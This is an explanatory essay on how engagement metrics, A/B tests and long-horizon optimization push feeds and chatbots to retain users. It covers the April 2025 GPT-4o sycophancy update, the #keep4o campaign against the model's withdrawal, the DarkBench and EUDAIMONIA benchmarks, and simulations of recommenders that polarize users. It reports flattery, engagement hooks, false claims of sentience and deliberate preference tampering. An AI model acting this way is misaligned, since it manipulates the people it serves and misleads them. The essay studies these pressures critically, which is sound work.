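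An account that searched for cooking videos and watched them to the end soon had a feed that was 44.5% cooking videos, compared with 8.5% for an account that skipped everything. A separate test copied an account that had been used to show interest in cooking and tracked the next 200 videos. Cooking made up 30.5% of the feed if the account kept watching those videos, 16% if it skipped them, and 4.75% if it marked them "Not interested". The last figure was statistically indistinguishable from the share in a feed with no personalization.

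The team then carried out 15 runs covering cooking, fitness and sports betting. The button reduced the topic more than skipping did in ten runs, and the two were about equally effective in the other five. In 11 of the 15 runs, an account that had skipped the topic and then went back to watching it received significantly more of it than a matching account that kept skipping. Among accounts that had used the button instead, this happened in only five runs.

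Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse, though it isn't necessarily a failure of control. A person who starts watching cooking videos again may want them back, and a feed that didn't adjust would be less responsive. But for someone trying to give up betting, a return to old habits can override a deliberate request.

An older audit found a similar effect on YouTube, but only on the homepage. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, had automated accounts watch 40 videos on a political or antireligious topic and then try to remove that topic from their recommendations. Clicking "Not interested" removed an average of 88% of the topic's recommendations from the homepage. None of the methods tested significantly reduced the topic's recommendations beside the video being played. The researchers also surveyed 300 American adults who used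 YouTube, and 44% did not know the button existed.

These percentages come from unusually persistent users. The TikTok accounts marked every relevant video and had no other interests, and Kaplan and colleagues warn that real people may see smaller effects. The results also may not last, since *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier audits were hard to reproduce and that their findings quickly went out of date. There is stronger evidence that feeds respond to deliberate signals than there is for how much they respond. For example, *AutoLike* (2025) used automated likes to steer TikTok's feed toward a chosen topic or mood, including sadness.

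Some newer controls let people describe in words what they want. In two studies of a feed-building tool for the social network Bluesky, *PILOT* (2025) found that quick reactions suited people who were browsing, while written rules suited those who wanted to be precise. People also needed to see what the tool had recorded about them so that they could correct it.

Meta has built a much larger system of this kind. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Shape Your Feed*, describe how people can type or speak requests such as "less clickbait", which the software adds to a stored profile. It removes items that clearly conflict with the profile and ranks the rest by

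*w* × (match with the profile) + (1 − *w*) × (predicted engagement).

In Meta's A/B tests, the system made feeds more relevant and improved how users felt about them. The weight *w* determines how much a person's stated wishes count relative to the prediction from their behavior. If *w* is small, a request changes the order of the feed only slightly, unless it triggers the filter that removes items. Xu and colleagues list user retention among the benefits of explaining recommendations, so a company can have commercial reasons to offer this kind of control.

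### Who leads and who follows

*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) shows that reacting almost instantly can put a platform at a disadvantage. The paper uses a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first, anticipating how a follower will respond.

If a company leaves its spam filter unchanged for months, spammers study it and write messages that get through, so the company leads and the spammers follow. If the company retrains the filter every few hours and spammers change their messages once a week, a message that beats the current filter is of little use. Spammers have to choose messages that will do well after the filter has adapted to them, which makes them the leaders. Some ride-hailing drivers have exploited a fast pricing algorithm in this way by logging off together, waiting for the apparent shortage to raise fares, and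 then logging back on.

Both sides can do better when the slower side leads. In one of the paper's examples, a company predicts an outcome from a measured feature whose true effect is 1, and people can inflate the feature by up to 2 units to get a better prediction. If the company commits to a rule first, people inflate by the full 2 units. The company expects this and gives the feature little weight, so people gain only 0.4. If people lead, they inflate by 1 unit because they know that inflating more would make the company give the feature less weight. They gain 0.5, and the company's loss from manipulation falls from 0.4 to 0.25.

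By this reasoning, users lead when a video feed updates within minutes and follow when a chatbot changes only with each new version. But leading here only means choosing with the other side's reaction in mind, so it doesn't help people who don't know how the system will react. The model also treats users as a single player, whereas the drivers had to coordinate, and it takes what people want as given.

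### How far ahead a user must plan

Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, asks what a user who also has impulses must do to lead. The model builds on one by Kleinberg and colleagues in which a reflective self and an impulsive self share control. In Shirali's version, the reflective self decides whether to start on an item, and the impulsive self decides how long to continue.

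One of Shirali's examples is a woman who wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. Suppose that once she starts listening, she stays for ten tracks if the app plays the singer and five if it plays calm music. A calm session is worth 10 to her and a session with the singer is worth 8. The app's algorithm maximizes listening.

If she accepts whatever the app offers, it will keep offering the singer. Calm music will produce more listening only if she accepts the singer less than half the time, since half of ten tracks is five.

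At first, the app cannot tell her apart from people who really prefer the singer. It starts with an estimate of how common each kind of listener is and revises it after each acceptance or refusal. If enough other people want calm music and act accordingly, the app offers it from the start and she doesn't have to do anything. Otherwise, it offers the singer first, and she has to refuse to show that she is different.

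Refusing means giving up 8 now in return for sessions worth 10 from the next step onward. Whether this is worthwhile depends on *γ*, the weight she puts on each step relative to the one before. Always accepting the singer is worth 8/(1 − *γ*) in total, and refusing once is worth 10*γ*/(1 − *γ*). She therefore refuses only if *γ* is greater than 0.8. Shirali expresses this as a planning horizon, 1/(1 − *γ*), which is roughly the number of steps she takes into account. If calm music is worth *b* and the singer *a*, the horizon must exceed

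*b*/(*b* − *a*),

which is five steps here. If the singer were worth 9, it would be ten. The closer the two options are in value, the further ahead she has to look, although she also has less to gain. A listener with a shorter horizon accepts the singer every time, and the app continues to treat her as a fan.

Now suppose the app adds a button for showing disinterest, and pressing it costs her a small effort *c*. She can then accept the singer just under half the time and let the button do the rest of the signaling. During the step in which she reveals her preference, she gets about half of 8, minus *c*, instead of nothing. Writing *ρ* for the ratio of the two listening times (5/10), the horizon now has to exceed

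(*b* − *ρa* + *c*)/(*b* − *a*).

With *c* = 1, that is 3.5 steps instead of five. At *c* = 4 the advantage disappears, so the button helps only if it is easy to use. "Not interested" is a signal of this kind, and the platform largely determines how much effort it takes to use. On TikTok, users have to open the "Share" menu or press and hold the video to find it.

Shirali assumes that people know what each option is worth to them, that their interests stay fixed during a session, and that the algorithm correctly predicts how each kind of user behaves. The model can therefore represent users failing to teach an algorithm what they want, but not the algorithm changing their interests.

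### Settings and memory in chatbots

Chatbot users can often adapt a system by telling it what they want. ChatGPT, for example, lets people write custom instructions that apply to every conversation, choose a preset personality, and have the product remember details from earlier chats. The product supplies these settings to the model as text, so they take effect without retraining. But users can apply them only to the models a company offers. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in 2025, people who wanted it back had to protest publicly.

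The conflict between impulse and reflection remains. Shirali gives the example of a therapy chatbot whose reassuring mode keeps people talking longer but delays their progress. Telling the chatbot to be more challenging would be an easy way to send a clear signal, but the person first has to realize that they need the challenge. König argues that controlling an algorithm requires people to examine their own goals and express them in terms the system can use. Everyday language makes it easier to express goals, but people still have to examine them. A menu of personalities is even easier to use, but it limits people to characters the company has written.

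When a chatbot has memory, the user no longer writes the whole description. According to Xu and colleagues, Meta's feed system, which also accepts requests through the company's AI assistant, merges similar requests, gives more weight to recurring ones, removes contradictions and adds related interests. It can therefore record an interest the person never mentioned. If a chatbot's memory works similarly, people need to be able to read and correct it, as *PILOT* found with feeds.

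Far less public evidence exists about the effects of these chatbot settings than about feed controls. Researchers could adapt the TikTok method by giving two accounts the same history, telling the chatbot in one of them not to flatter the user, and comparing the replies over many conversations. Asking people whether they feel in control would not be enough, because placebo controls can produce the same feeling. Continued use would not show that the settings work either, because a chatbot that has stored months of someone's work is harder to leave.

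## How testing and training select products that keep their users

The way a company chooses between versions of a product can also make the product harder to leave, even if nobody planned that. Engineers constantly propose changes, such as a new ranking formula or a friendlier tone, and the company compares versions in A/B tests. If it keeps whichever version gets more return visits and builds the next change on that version, the process selects for products that bring users back.

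Because users get versions at random, a large enough difference in return visits almost certainly comes from the change. But the test doesn't show why people came back, so the company selects unconsciously, in Darwin's sense, for whatever caused the increase.

### How small an effect a test can find

Suppose 60% of users return the following week, and a new version would raise this to 61%. The company accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists (5% significance) and wants an 80% chance of detecting the real one (80% power). The number of users it needs in each group is approximately

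*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two return rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal curve that match the chosen significance and power. The result is about 37,500, so the company would want roughly 38,000 users per group.

A start-up with 10,000 users can't run this test, but a large firm can run many at once. Because the difference is squared in the formula, detecting an effect one-tenth the size takes about a hundred times as many people. Detecting a rise from 60% to 60.1% would therefore take about 3.8 million users per group. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the two groups together would have been only 1.5% of its users.

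If a change brings back one person in a thousand who otherwise would not have returned, no individual could notice the effect, but across 500 million people it means half a million more returning users. Small gains also add up if the company keeps each one and builds on it. Some of the changes it keeps will have no real effect, because out of 100 changes that do nothing, two or three will look like improvements by chance.

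A/B tests alone are unlikely to have shaped much of how today's chatbots behave, because they provide so little information. Each decision to release an update or drop it answers one yes-or-no question, which is one bit. Meta's 15 versions of its character model, with one such decision each, would supply 15 bits, enough to pick one option out of about 33,000, while a language model has billions of parameters. The tests work more like a filter on what engineers and training produce.

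Training on user feedback uses far more information than a retention test, because every rated reply is a separate signal. The two are more powerful together, because training can produce a model that pleases people in ways its makers never specified, and that model can then beat a less pleasing one in a retention test. Retention tests may also matter more as companies test more often. OpenAI bought Statsig, which makes A/B testing software, in September 2025.

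### How retention became the goal

Return visits were not always the measure of success. Between 2011 and 2016, the anthropologist Nick Seaver did fieldwork among American developers of music recommender systems. *Captivating algorithms* (Seaver, 2018) quotes the chief scientist of a personalized radio company, whom Seaver calls Mike, on how the company treats new listeners: "I'm just trying to get you hooked." Mike also described his job as making sure the music was awesome, and apparently saw no conflict between the two aims.

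In the 1990s, developers built recommenders to help people find things in large catalogs. They judged a system by how closely it predicted the ratings people would give, usually measured by root mean square error. In 2009, Netflix paid a million dollars to a team that had reduced this error by 10%, but it never used the winning algorithm. By then, Netflix was moving from mailing DVDs to streaming, and it wanted recommendations that kept subscribers watching.

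Researchers were losing faith in ratings too. People often rated the same item differently on different occasions, which limited how accurate any prediction could be. Surveys also found that, past a certain point, better predictions didn't make users more satisfied. Streaming services had plenty of other data in their logs, which recorded every skip, replay and abandoned video. Developers began to treat continued use as a sign of satisfaction. Seaver calls the resulting measures, which include daily active users and session length, "captivation metrics".

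Many developers told Seaver that they wanted to help users, while their business colleagues wanted to capture them. Treating retention as satisfaction eased this tension, because raising retention now seemed to serve both aims. Mike boasted that his company measured every change for its effect on listening and retention. New listeners got hits because the system had no data about them yet. If they stayed, the system used their listening data to make more personal choices.

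Seaver compares recommenders to animal traps, which work only if the hunter has studied the prey's habits and the prey then behaves as expected. His fieldwork is good evidence of how developers came to think about their work, but it didn't measure what happened to listeners' tastes. The fieldwork also helps explain how these companies could plan to retain users and then do so without anyone having to work out how, once they had a metric and a stream of tests.

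### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented chatbot case also began with a change in what the company measured. In early 2023, OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, recalled that this was controversial because colleagues had cared more about impressive research demonstrations than about use. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) include his account in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a *New York Times* investigation that draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They report that by April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure.

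That month OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Engineers made many candidate versions, kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety, and gave these to some users in A/B tests. Four employees told the *Times* that users preferred the replies of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update became so agreeable. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like a reply. For this update it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and users sometimes favor replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes, including ones to memory, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting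 sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. On this account, the flattery came from training, and the A/B test failed to stop it.

OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to new models and judge how they felt to use. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH seemed off. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team found it too eager to prolong conversations and validate users, and set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. OpenAI acknowledges only that some testers felt the behavior was slightly off, and says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy.

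OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. In both accounts, management had to weigh a few people's impressions against good scores and favorable user data, and decided based on the data.

OpenAI began releasing the update on April 24 and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

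It isn't clear why the test users liked a version that so many others mocked. Perhaps each of them saw only their own conversations, in which the praise was pleasant and fairly believable, whereas people could compare notes after the release and see that it praised everyone. Or the loudest critics may not have been typical users. Users noticed the problem after the release, and their complaints achieved in two days what the company's measurements had not. Reef fish respond similarly when they chase off a cleaner wrasse that cheats.

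The rollback did not remove the sycophancy completely. The restored version, known as GG, dated from late March and was among "the last couple of" updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic. OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose GG's gains in math, science and coding. Companies select whole versions, so an unwanted trait can survive because it comes with useful ones. Geneticists call the equivalent process in living things hitchhiking.

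In its first post, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In the second, it promised to add sycophancy tests and to block releases over behavior problems even when A/B results look good, which would allow concerns about behavior to override selection for retention.

The commercial pressure continued. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Employees told the *Times* that in October Turley declared a "Code Orange" and wrote that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that safety researchers had earlier proposed nudging people in very long sessions to take a break. The proposal made no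 progress for months, partly because some colleagues found the study behind it too small.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users on August 7, 2025, when it introduced GPT-5. Protests began within hours under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days Altman restored the old model as an option for paying users. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts on X from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Some users had spent a long time learning its quirks and building routines around its output, and saw its removal as the loss of that effort.

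The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people perform for an audience on social media. A longer study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), found a similar mixture of motives. It used a language model to sort 61,846 posts that 6,270 accounts had made by the end of March 2026. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or the continuity of a relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its replies, and 29% users' rights. Users argued in 28% of these posts that no adequate replacement existed, but only 2% of all posts with interpretable content were mainly about finding one.

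OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13 because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, though at ChatGPT's size that could be hundreds of thousands of people. OpenAI also said that feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o's warmth had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users could now adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT was. The company's response to the protest may therefore have preserved part of what people missed in GPT-4o's successors.

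Not everyone accepted the successors. As GPT-4o's retirement approached, some people tried to build their own copies (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). In its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), the #keep4o movement called the retirement a "calculated breach of trust". A Chinese version from the #keep4o community (2026) lists the demands, including restored access, an apology and publication of the model's weights, the learned numbers that would let others run it.

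The campaign to save GPT-4o continued after the model was removed from ChatGPT. In October 2026, *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), described a new proposal for OpenAI to release the weights as an archive. Developers can still use some versions of GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, but Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that this access will end in January 2027. Users have since petitioned to keep other products. *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026) opposes the retirement of older voice features on December 11.

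For about six months, a model stayed in service because people were attached to it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) relays one researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional rapport can lead its users to oppose its withdrawal, which makes the attachment a safety concern. A model can benefit from this protection without intending to, as wheat benefits from the people who protect it. The same paper tested the users' claim that later models were colder and, as its title indicates, did not find that empathy was what had changed.

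### What the GPT-4o case is evidence of

OpenAI's April update is good evidence of selection for retention. Employees described a test of several candidates, won by HH, the version people returned to more often, and OpenAI confirms that positive signals from test users decided the release. Researchers rarely see this kind of company record. But HH differed from the other candidates in several respects at once, and OpenAI has published neither the return rates nor a test of sycophancy alone. People may have returned because HH was sycophantic, or because it had better memory and happened to be sycophantic too.

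There is no sign that GPT-4o planned to make people use it more. The training OpenAI describes rewarded individual replies, and nothing in either post suggests that it took into account whether users came back. In principle, a model could learn from its training data that companies drop versions that fail A/B tests, and could then try to pass them, but nobody has shown that GPT-4o did this.

The campaign is relevant to a different possibility, that using the product increased later use as a side effect. People who had spent months adapting to GPT-4o clearly found it harder to give up. But those who posted were a small, self-selected group, and no study compared them with similar people who had never used the model. Their attachment also does not show that their preferences shifted, since GPT-4o may have met a need they already had.

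### What companies measure and how their models score

When the *Times* asked OpenAI about its goals, spokesperson Hannah Wong said the company aims for "healthy engagement" and gave its usual reason for tracking return visits, which is that they show ChatGPT is useful. The developers Seaver studied drew much the same inference from their logs a decade earlier.

Retention measures are spreading to systems that revise themselves. *Sports Agent* (2026) describes a chatbot for questions about sports data that its developers present as self-evolving. They compared the original system in July 2026 with the evolved one in October. The share of users who came back exactly seven days after their first visit was 2.39 times as high in October, and the share of sessions with at least three questions was 1.5 times as high. Because the versions ran in different months rather than in an A/B test, and interest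 in sports varies with the season, the figures don't show how much of the increase came from the software.

Conversations may last longer when chatbots behave in ways that would worry most developers. Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analyzed the conversations of people who had often exchanged thousands of messages with chatbots. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Conversations also tended to last longer after the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. These are correlations, and people who were already absorbed may have invited such replies. If the replies do prolong conversations, however, a test that rewards length would favor them even if no one intended the chatbot to express romantic interest.

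Outsiders can't see the companies' A/B tests, but they can check whether released models use tactics that would hold people's attention. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models with 660 prompts designed to elicit six kinds of manipulative behavior. Other language models judged the replies. One category, user retention, covers attempts to create a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what the chatbot is. Such attempts appeared in 77% of replies on average, ranging from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B. GPT-4o's rate was 84%.

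Those rates are weak evidence of how often models behave this way in ordinary conversations, because the prompts invited the behavior. Kran and colleagues also tested models without the private instructions that companies add in their products. Friendliness is also only one way a product can keep its users. GPT-4o scored just 16% for sycophancy in tests published the month before the sycophantic update, so a low score for one version doesn't guarantee a low score for the next.

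*DarkBench+* (Liu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to nearly 40 models and several languages and found significant risks of manipulation in the reasoning that some models show users.

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a more recent benchmark, uses 969 opening messages selected from a public archive of ChatGPT conversations, some of them rewritten. It checks the replies against nine requirements. One forbids "engagement hooks", meaning any tactic that prolongs a conversation, encourages return visits or fosters dependency beyond what the user asked for. Others forbid flattery, claims of emotion and offers to replace human relationships.

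The overall results show rapid but uneven improvement, as the table shows for a selection of the 26 models.

| Model | Share of checks violated |
|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 67.3% |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 27.2% |
| Claude-Opus-5.5 (September 2026) | 28.6% |
| GPT-6-Astra (September 2026) | 19.2% |
| Grok-4.7 (September 2026) | 13.8% |

Huang and colleagues made their opening messages public in May 2026, so developers could have trained later models on them. But Grok-4.7 and GPT-6-Astra also had the lowest rates, 20.1% and 24.0%, in longer conversations that the team kept private. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Alibaba remained around 60%. Giving a model more time to reason made no difference.

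For the leading companies, these rates mostly fell with each release, whereas they should have risen if selection for retention had overwhelmed everything else. This suggests that developers can reduce such behavior when they measure it or when the public complains. The totals are only a loose guide to retention, though, because they include other kinds of violations. One of the most common was failing to correct users who seemed to think they weren't talking to an AI. A model could improve on several such requirements while its use of engagement hooks stayed the same.

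A test focused on retention would use cases where helping users conflicts with keeping them. A chatbot that has fully answered a question might still suggest another topic. It might guess when it should admit ignorance, because the admission could send the user to a competitor, or recommend an upgrade to its own paid plan when a rival offers the feature free. A tutoring chatbot might teach less in each session so that the student needs more sessions. Developers could run the same cases on successive versions, before and after a round of A/B testing, and see whether helpful answers become rarer. *DarkBench* and *EUDAIMONIA* cover only some of these behaviors.

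### What would change the pressure

How a company makes money affects which versions of its product it wants to keep. An ad-funded company gets another chance to show an ad with every extra session, while extra sessions under a flat monthly subscription add computing costs but no revenue. A change that adds ten minutes of idle chat a day without affecting renewals is therefore a gain for the ad-funded company and a loss for the subscription company.

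Companies that charge subscriptions also face pressure to retain people. Netflix stopped prioritizing accurate predictions partly because it needed its subscribers to stay, and Kran and colleagues based their categories mainly on the incentives behind subscription chatbots. A person who feels unable to leave a companion is likely to keep subscribing. Competition matters with or without subscriptions. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* describes a leaked OpenAI strategy paper from early 2025, which presented ChatGPT as a "super assistant" that would compete with human interaction as well as with other software.

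Companies can also change what they measure. Longer tests remove traits whose appeal wears off, such as praise that becomes tiresome after a month, and OpenAI's plan to weigh long-term satisfaction should help with those. It would do less about traits that users grow more attached to over time. Many of the people who campaigned for GPT-4o were long-time, very satisfied users, so their attachment would have raised its score in a satisfaction survey. A veto by people who judge behavior directly avoids this problem, but it only works if managers accept a lower return rate.

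Laws could impose limits that companies don't choose for themselves. As Kran and colleagues note, the European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques that impair people's ability to choose freely. The ban has applied since February 2025 and covers techniques with the "objective, or the effect" of materially distorting behavior, so it could apply to products that nobody designed to manipulate. But the techniques must also be subliminal, deceptive or purposefully manipulative, and significant harm must result or be reasonably likely. It may be hard to show that a product change meets those conditions when it produces only a small gain in an A/B test.

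For feeds, the EU relies more on its Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke this law, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its personalized recommender. The finding is not final, and TikTok can contest it. The law suits unplanned effects better than the AI Act's ban does, because a platform can break it by failing to reduce a risk it never intended to create.

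California has separate laws for feeds and companion chatbots. SB 976, passed in 2024, restricts personalized "addictive feeds" for minors without a parent's consent, and the industry group NetChoice has challenged it in court. SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is AI where a reasonable person might be misled, and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Operators must also remind known minors at least every three hours to take a break. An early draft of SB 243 would also have barred operators from encouraging more engagement or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals. Legislators removed that provision, so a company can follow the law and still choose between versions of its chatbot by how often users return.

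The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has so far approached companion chatbots by using its power to demand information. Huang and colleagues cite the inquiry it opened in September 2025, when it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Character.AI and xAI, to explain how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm before and after release. Such orders can obtain internal records of versions, tests and release decisions. In GPT-4o's case, this information became public only because a failure was embarrassing and employees talked to reporters.

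## When an optimizer gains by changing what users want

A company can select products that change their users even if no one planned the change. A system that maximizes engagement over many sessions can also plan such changes. It can gain by giving up some engagement now if that makes a user easier to engage later.

Suppose a recommender earns an average of 0.6 clicks per session by serving a user's existing tastes. It could instead push a topic the user doesn't much care for. That earns only 0.3 clicks per session for three sessions, but by then the user has acquired a taste for the topic, and every later session earns 0.9. Over *n* sessions, where *n* is at least three, leaving tastes alone earns 0.6*n*. Shifting them earns

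3 × 0.3 + 0.9(*n* − 3) = 0.9*n* − 1.8.

After six sessions, both strategies have earned 3.6. A myopic optimizer, which maximizes only the next response, never shifts the user's tastes, because doing so would earn 0.3 on that response instead of 0.6. An optimizer that plans over more than six sessions shifts them.

Many systems have no fixed cutoff and give each session a weight of *γ* relative to the one before. The optimizer then gains by shifting if 0.3 + 0.6*γ*³ is greater than 0.6, which requires a *γ* above about 0.79. The music listener in Shirali's example needed almost the same patience, a *γ* above 0.8, to gain by teaching the app what she wanted.

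The software doesn't need any concept of taste to do this. It only has to learn which sequences of items lead to more clicks.

### Measuring a shift against a baseline

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes how a company could estimate such shifts before it releases a recommender. The paper represents a user's preferences as a list of numbers, the vector *u*, and each item as a vector *x* of the same length. The engagement an item produces is *u* · *x*, calculated by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. For example, suppose each vector has two entries, one for cooking and one for betting. For a user with *u* = (0.7, 0.2), a pure betting video, *x* = (0, 1), produces engagement of 0.2. If *u* later becomes (0.3, 0.9), the same video produces engagement of 0.9.

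A recommender can't observe the preferences behind people's choices or anything else that affects their later behavior, such as what they expect the feed to offer. Each set of recommendations can change this hidden state. Carroll and colleagues train a model on past logs to infer the preferences that best explain each choice. They then use it to predict how the same users would change under a new recommender.

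To separate the recommender's influence from other changes, the researchers need a baseline for how preferences shift naturally. Ideally, this would be how preferences develop in someone who can see all the available content and choose freely from it. Nobody can observe that, so the researchers substitute a feed of random items. This removes the recommender's choices, but a random feed could also change people.

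Their distance measure is

*D* = Σ E[*x*ₜ · *u*ₜ − *x*ₜ · *u*ₜⁿᵃᵗ],

where *x*ₜ is the item the user chose at time *t*, *u*ₜ is the user's preferences under the recommender, *u*ₜⁿᵃᵗ is the preferences they would have had naturally, and E is an average over possible outcomes. If a person now values betting videos at 0.9 but would naturally have valued them at 0.2, each one they watch adds 0.7. The measure misses any change in taste that doesn't affect the value of the items people actually choose. The researchers also calculate a second distance, from the user's initial preferences.

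They tested this on simulated users because checking the estimates requires knowing people's true preferences. The simulated users gradually adopted preferences that they expected the feed to satisfy, an assumption borrowed from economics. The researchers also made users with certain preferences more predictable, so a recommender could gain by moving others toward those preferences. The table shows the value of the chosen items under three recommenders, judged by each set of preferences.

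| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender earned the most engagement, but its items were worth roughly nothing by its users' initial preferences. On the summed score, it did 35% worse than the myopic recommender, which did 40% worse than the recommender penalized for shifting users' preferences.

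This ranking is not very surprising, because the penalized recommender's training gave equal weight to the same three measures that make up the score, and the researchers deliberately chose a setting in which a recommender gains engagement by shifting preferences. The more informative result is that the penalty reduced engagement by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28.

The ranking also held when the researchers replaced the true rules of user behavior with their learned model, as a company would have to. But the learned model gave the unpenalized recommender a score of 7.17 when its true score was 3.36, so a company relying on it would have badly underestimated the shift. All the users were simulated, so these figures don't measure how much a real feed changes people's tastes.

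### A recommender that learned to polarize

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, use "user tampering" for cases where a recommender changes people's opinions to raise long-term engagement. They call tampering learnable if changing a user's interests can increase later reward. They say a recommender exploits it if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations did not affect interests.

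They then built a small simulation in which a recommender offers a user 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. One of the five users initially clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Drawing on studies of social media, the researchers added a backlash effect, in which articles from the opposing side gradually make partisan users more likely to click on articles from their own side.

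The recommender learned a three-phase strategy. For about the first quarter of the session, it showed left-wing users mostly left-wing and centrist articles to identify their politics. It then showed them mainly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on but which made them more partisan. In the second half, it switched to left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and used the same approach on users who had not appeared in training. It could not polarize centrists, so it showed them articles that matched their tastes.

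This is good evidence that the recommender was exploiting the backlash effect, because one that only served people's current tastes would gain nothing by showing them articles they were likely to ignore. Yet a crude alternative, which recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the most successful source, earned similar rewards. Training still ended in polarization each time the researchers repeated it. A company could therefore end up with a polarizing recommender even if it would lose almost nothing by choosing a different one.

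### Shifts that need no planning

A myopic recommender can also change tastes through a feedback loop. Suppose a user clicks on 50% of cooking videos and 48% of music videos, and each video they see raises their click rate for its topic by one percentage point. The recommender shows cooking every time. After 20 videos, the user clicks on 70% of cooking videos and still 48% of music videos.

If each music video raised the click rate by two points, a recommender that planned far enough ahead would show music from the start, while the myopic one would still show cooking. A feedback loop strengthens the taste that is already ahead, but a recommender that plans can build up a weaker taste if doing so will bring more clicks later. Recommendations that go against a user's current tastes are therefore better evidence of planning than a taste that grows stronger.

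Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean changes that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs. These include changes in what individual users like and in who the users are. A news feed's average accuracy at predicting clicks might rise because its readers' interests have narrowed, or because readers with unusual interests have left. In the second case, nobody's preferences have to change.

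Krueger and colleagues tested whether myopic training reliably prevents a system from exploiting such shifts. In one test, a program repeatedly chooses between cooperating and defecting. Defecting gains it half a point now but lowers its score by a full point in the next round. A truly myopic program should therefore always defect, and the programs given ordinary myopic training did.

The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many programs side by side, regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly varies their settings. With large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate, giving up points now for more points later. Each program's own training still didn't count future points, but selection between programs favored those that happened to act in ways that earned them more points later.

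Myopia can fail even without an outer loop. A common learning method, set to ignore future rewards, persistently cooperated in three of five runs. Its choices tended to repeat, so cooperation usually followed cooperation and appeared to earn more reward than it did.

In a simulated news service, the outer loop improved prediction accuracy sooner, but it also made readers' interests change more and the readership change faster. These extra changes appeared only in programs that predicted clicks with more than 60% accuracy. The simulation assumed that reading about a topic increases interest in it, so the experiment shows only that selection can amplify such an effect.

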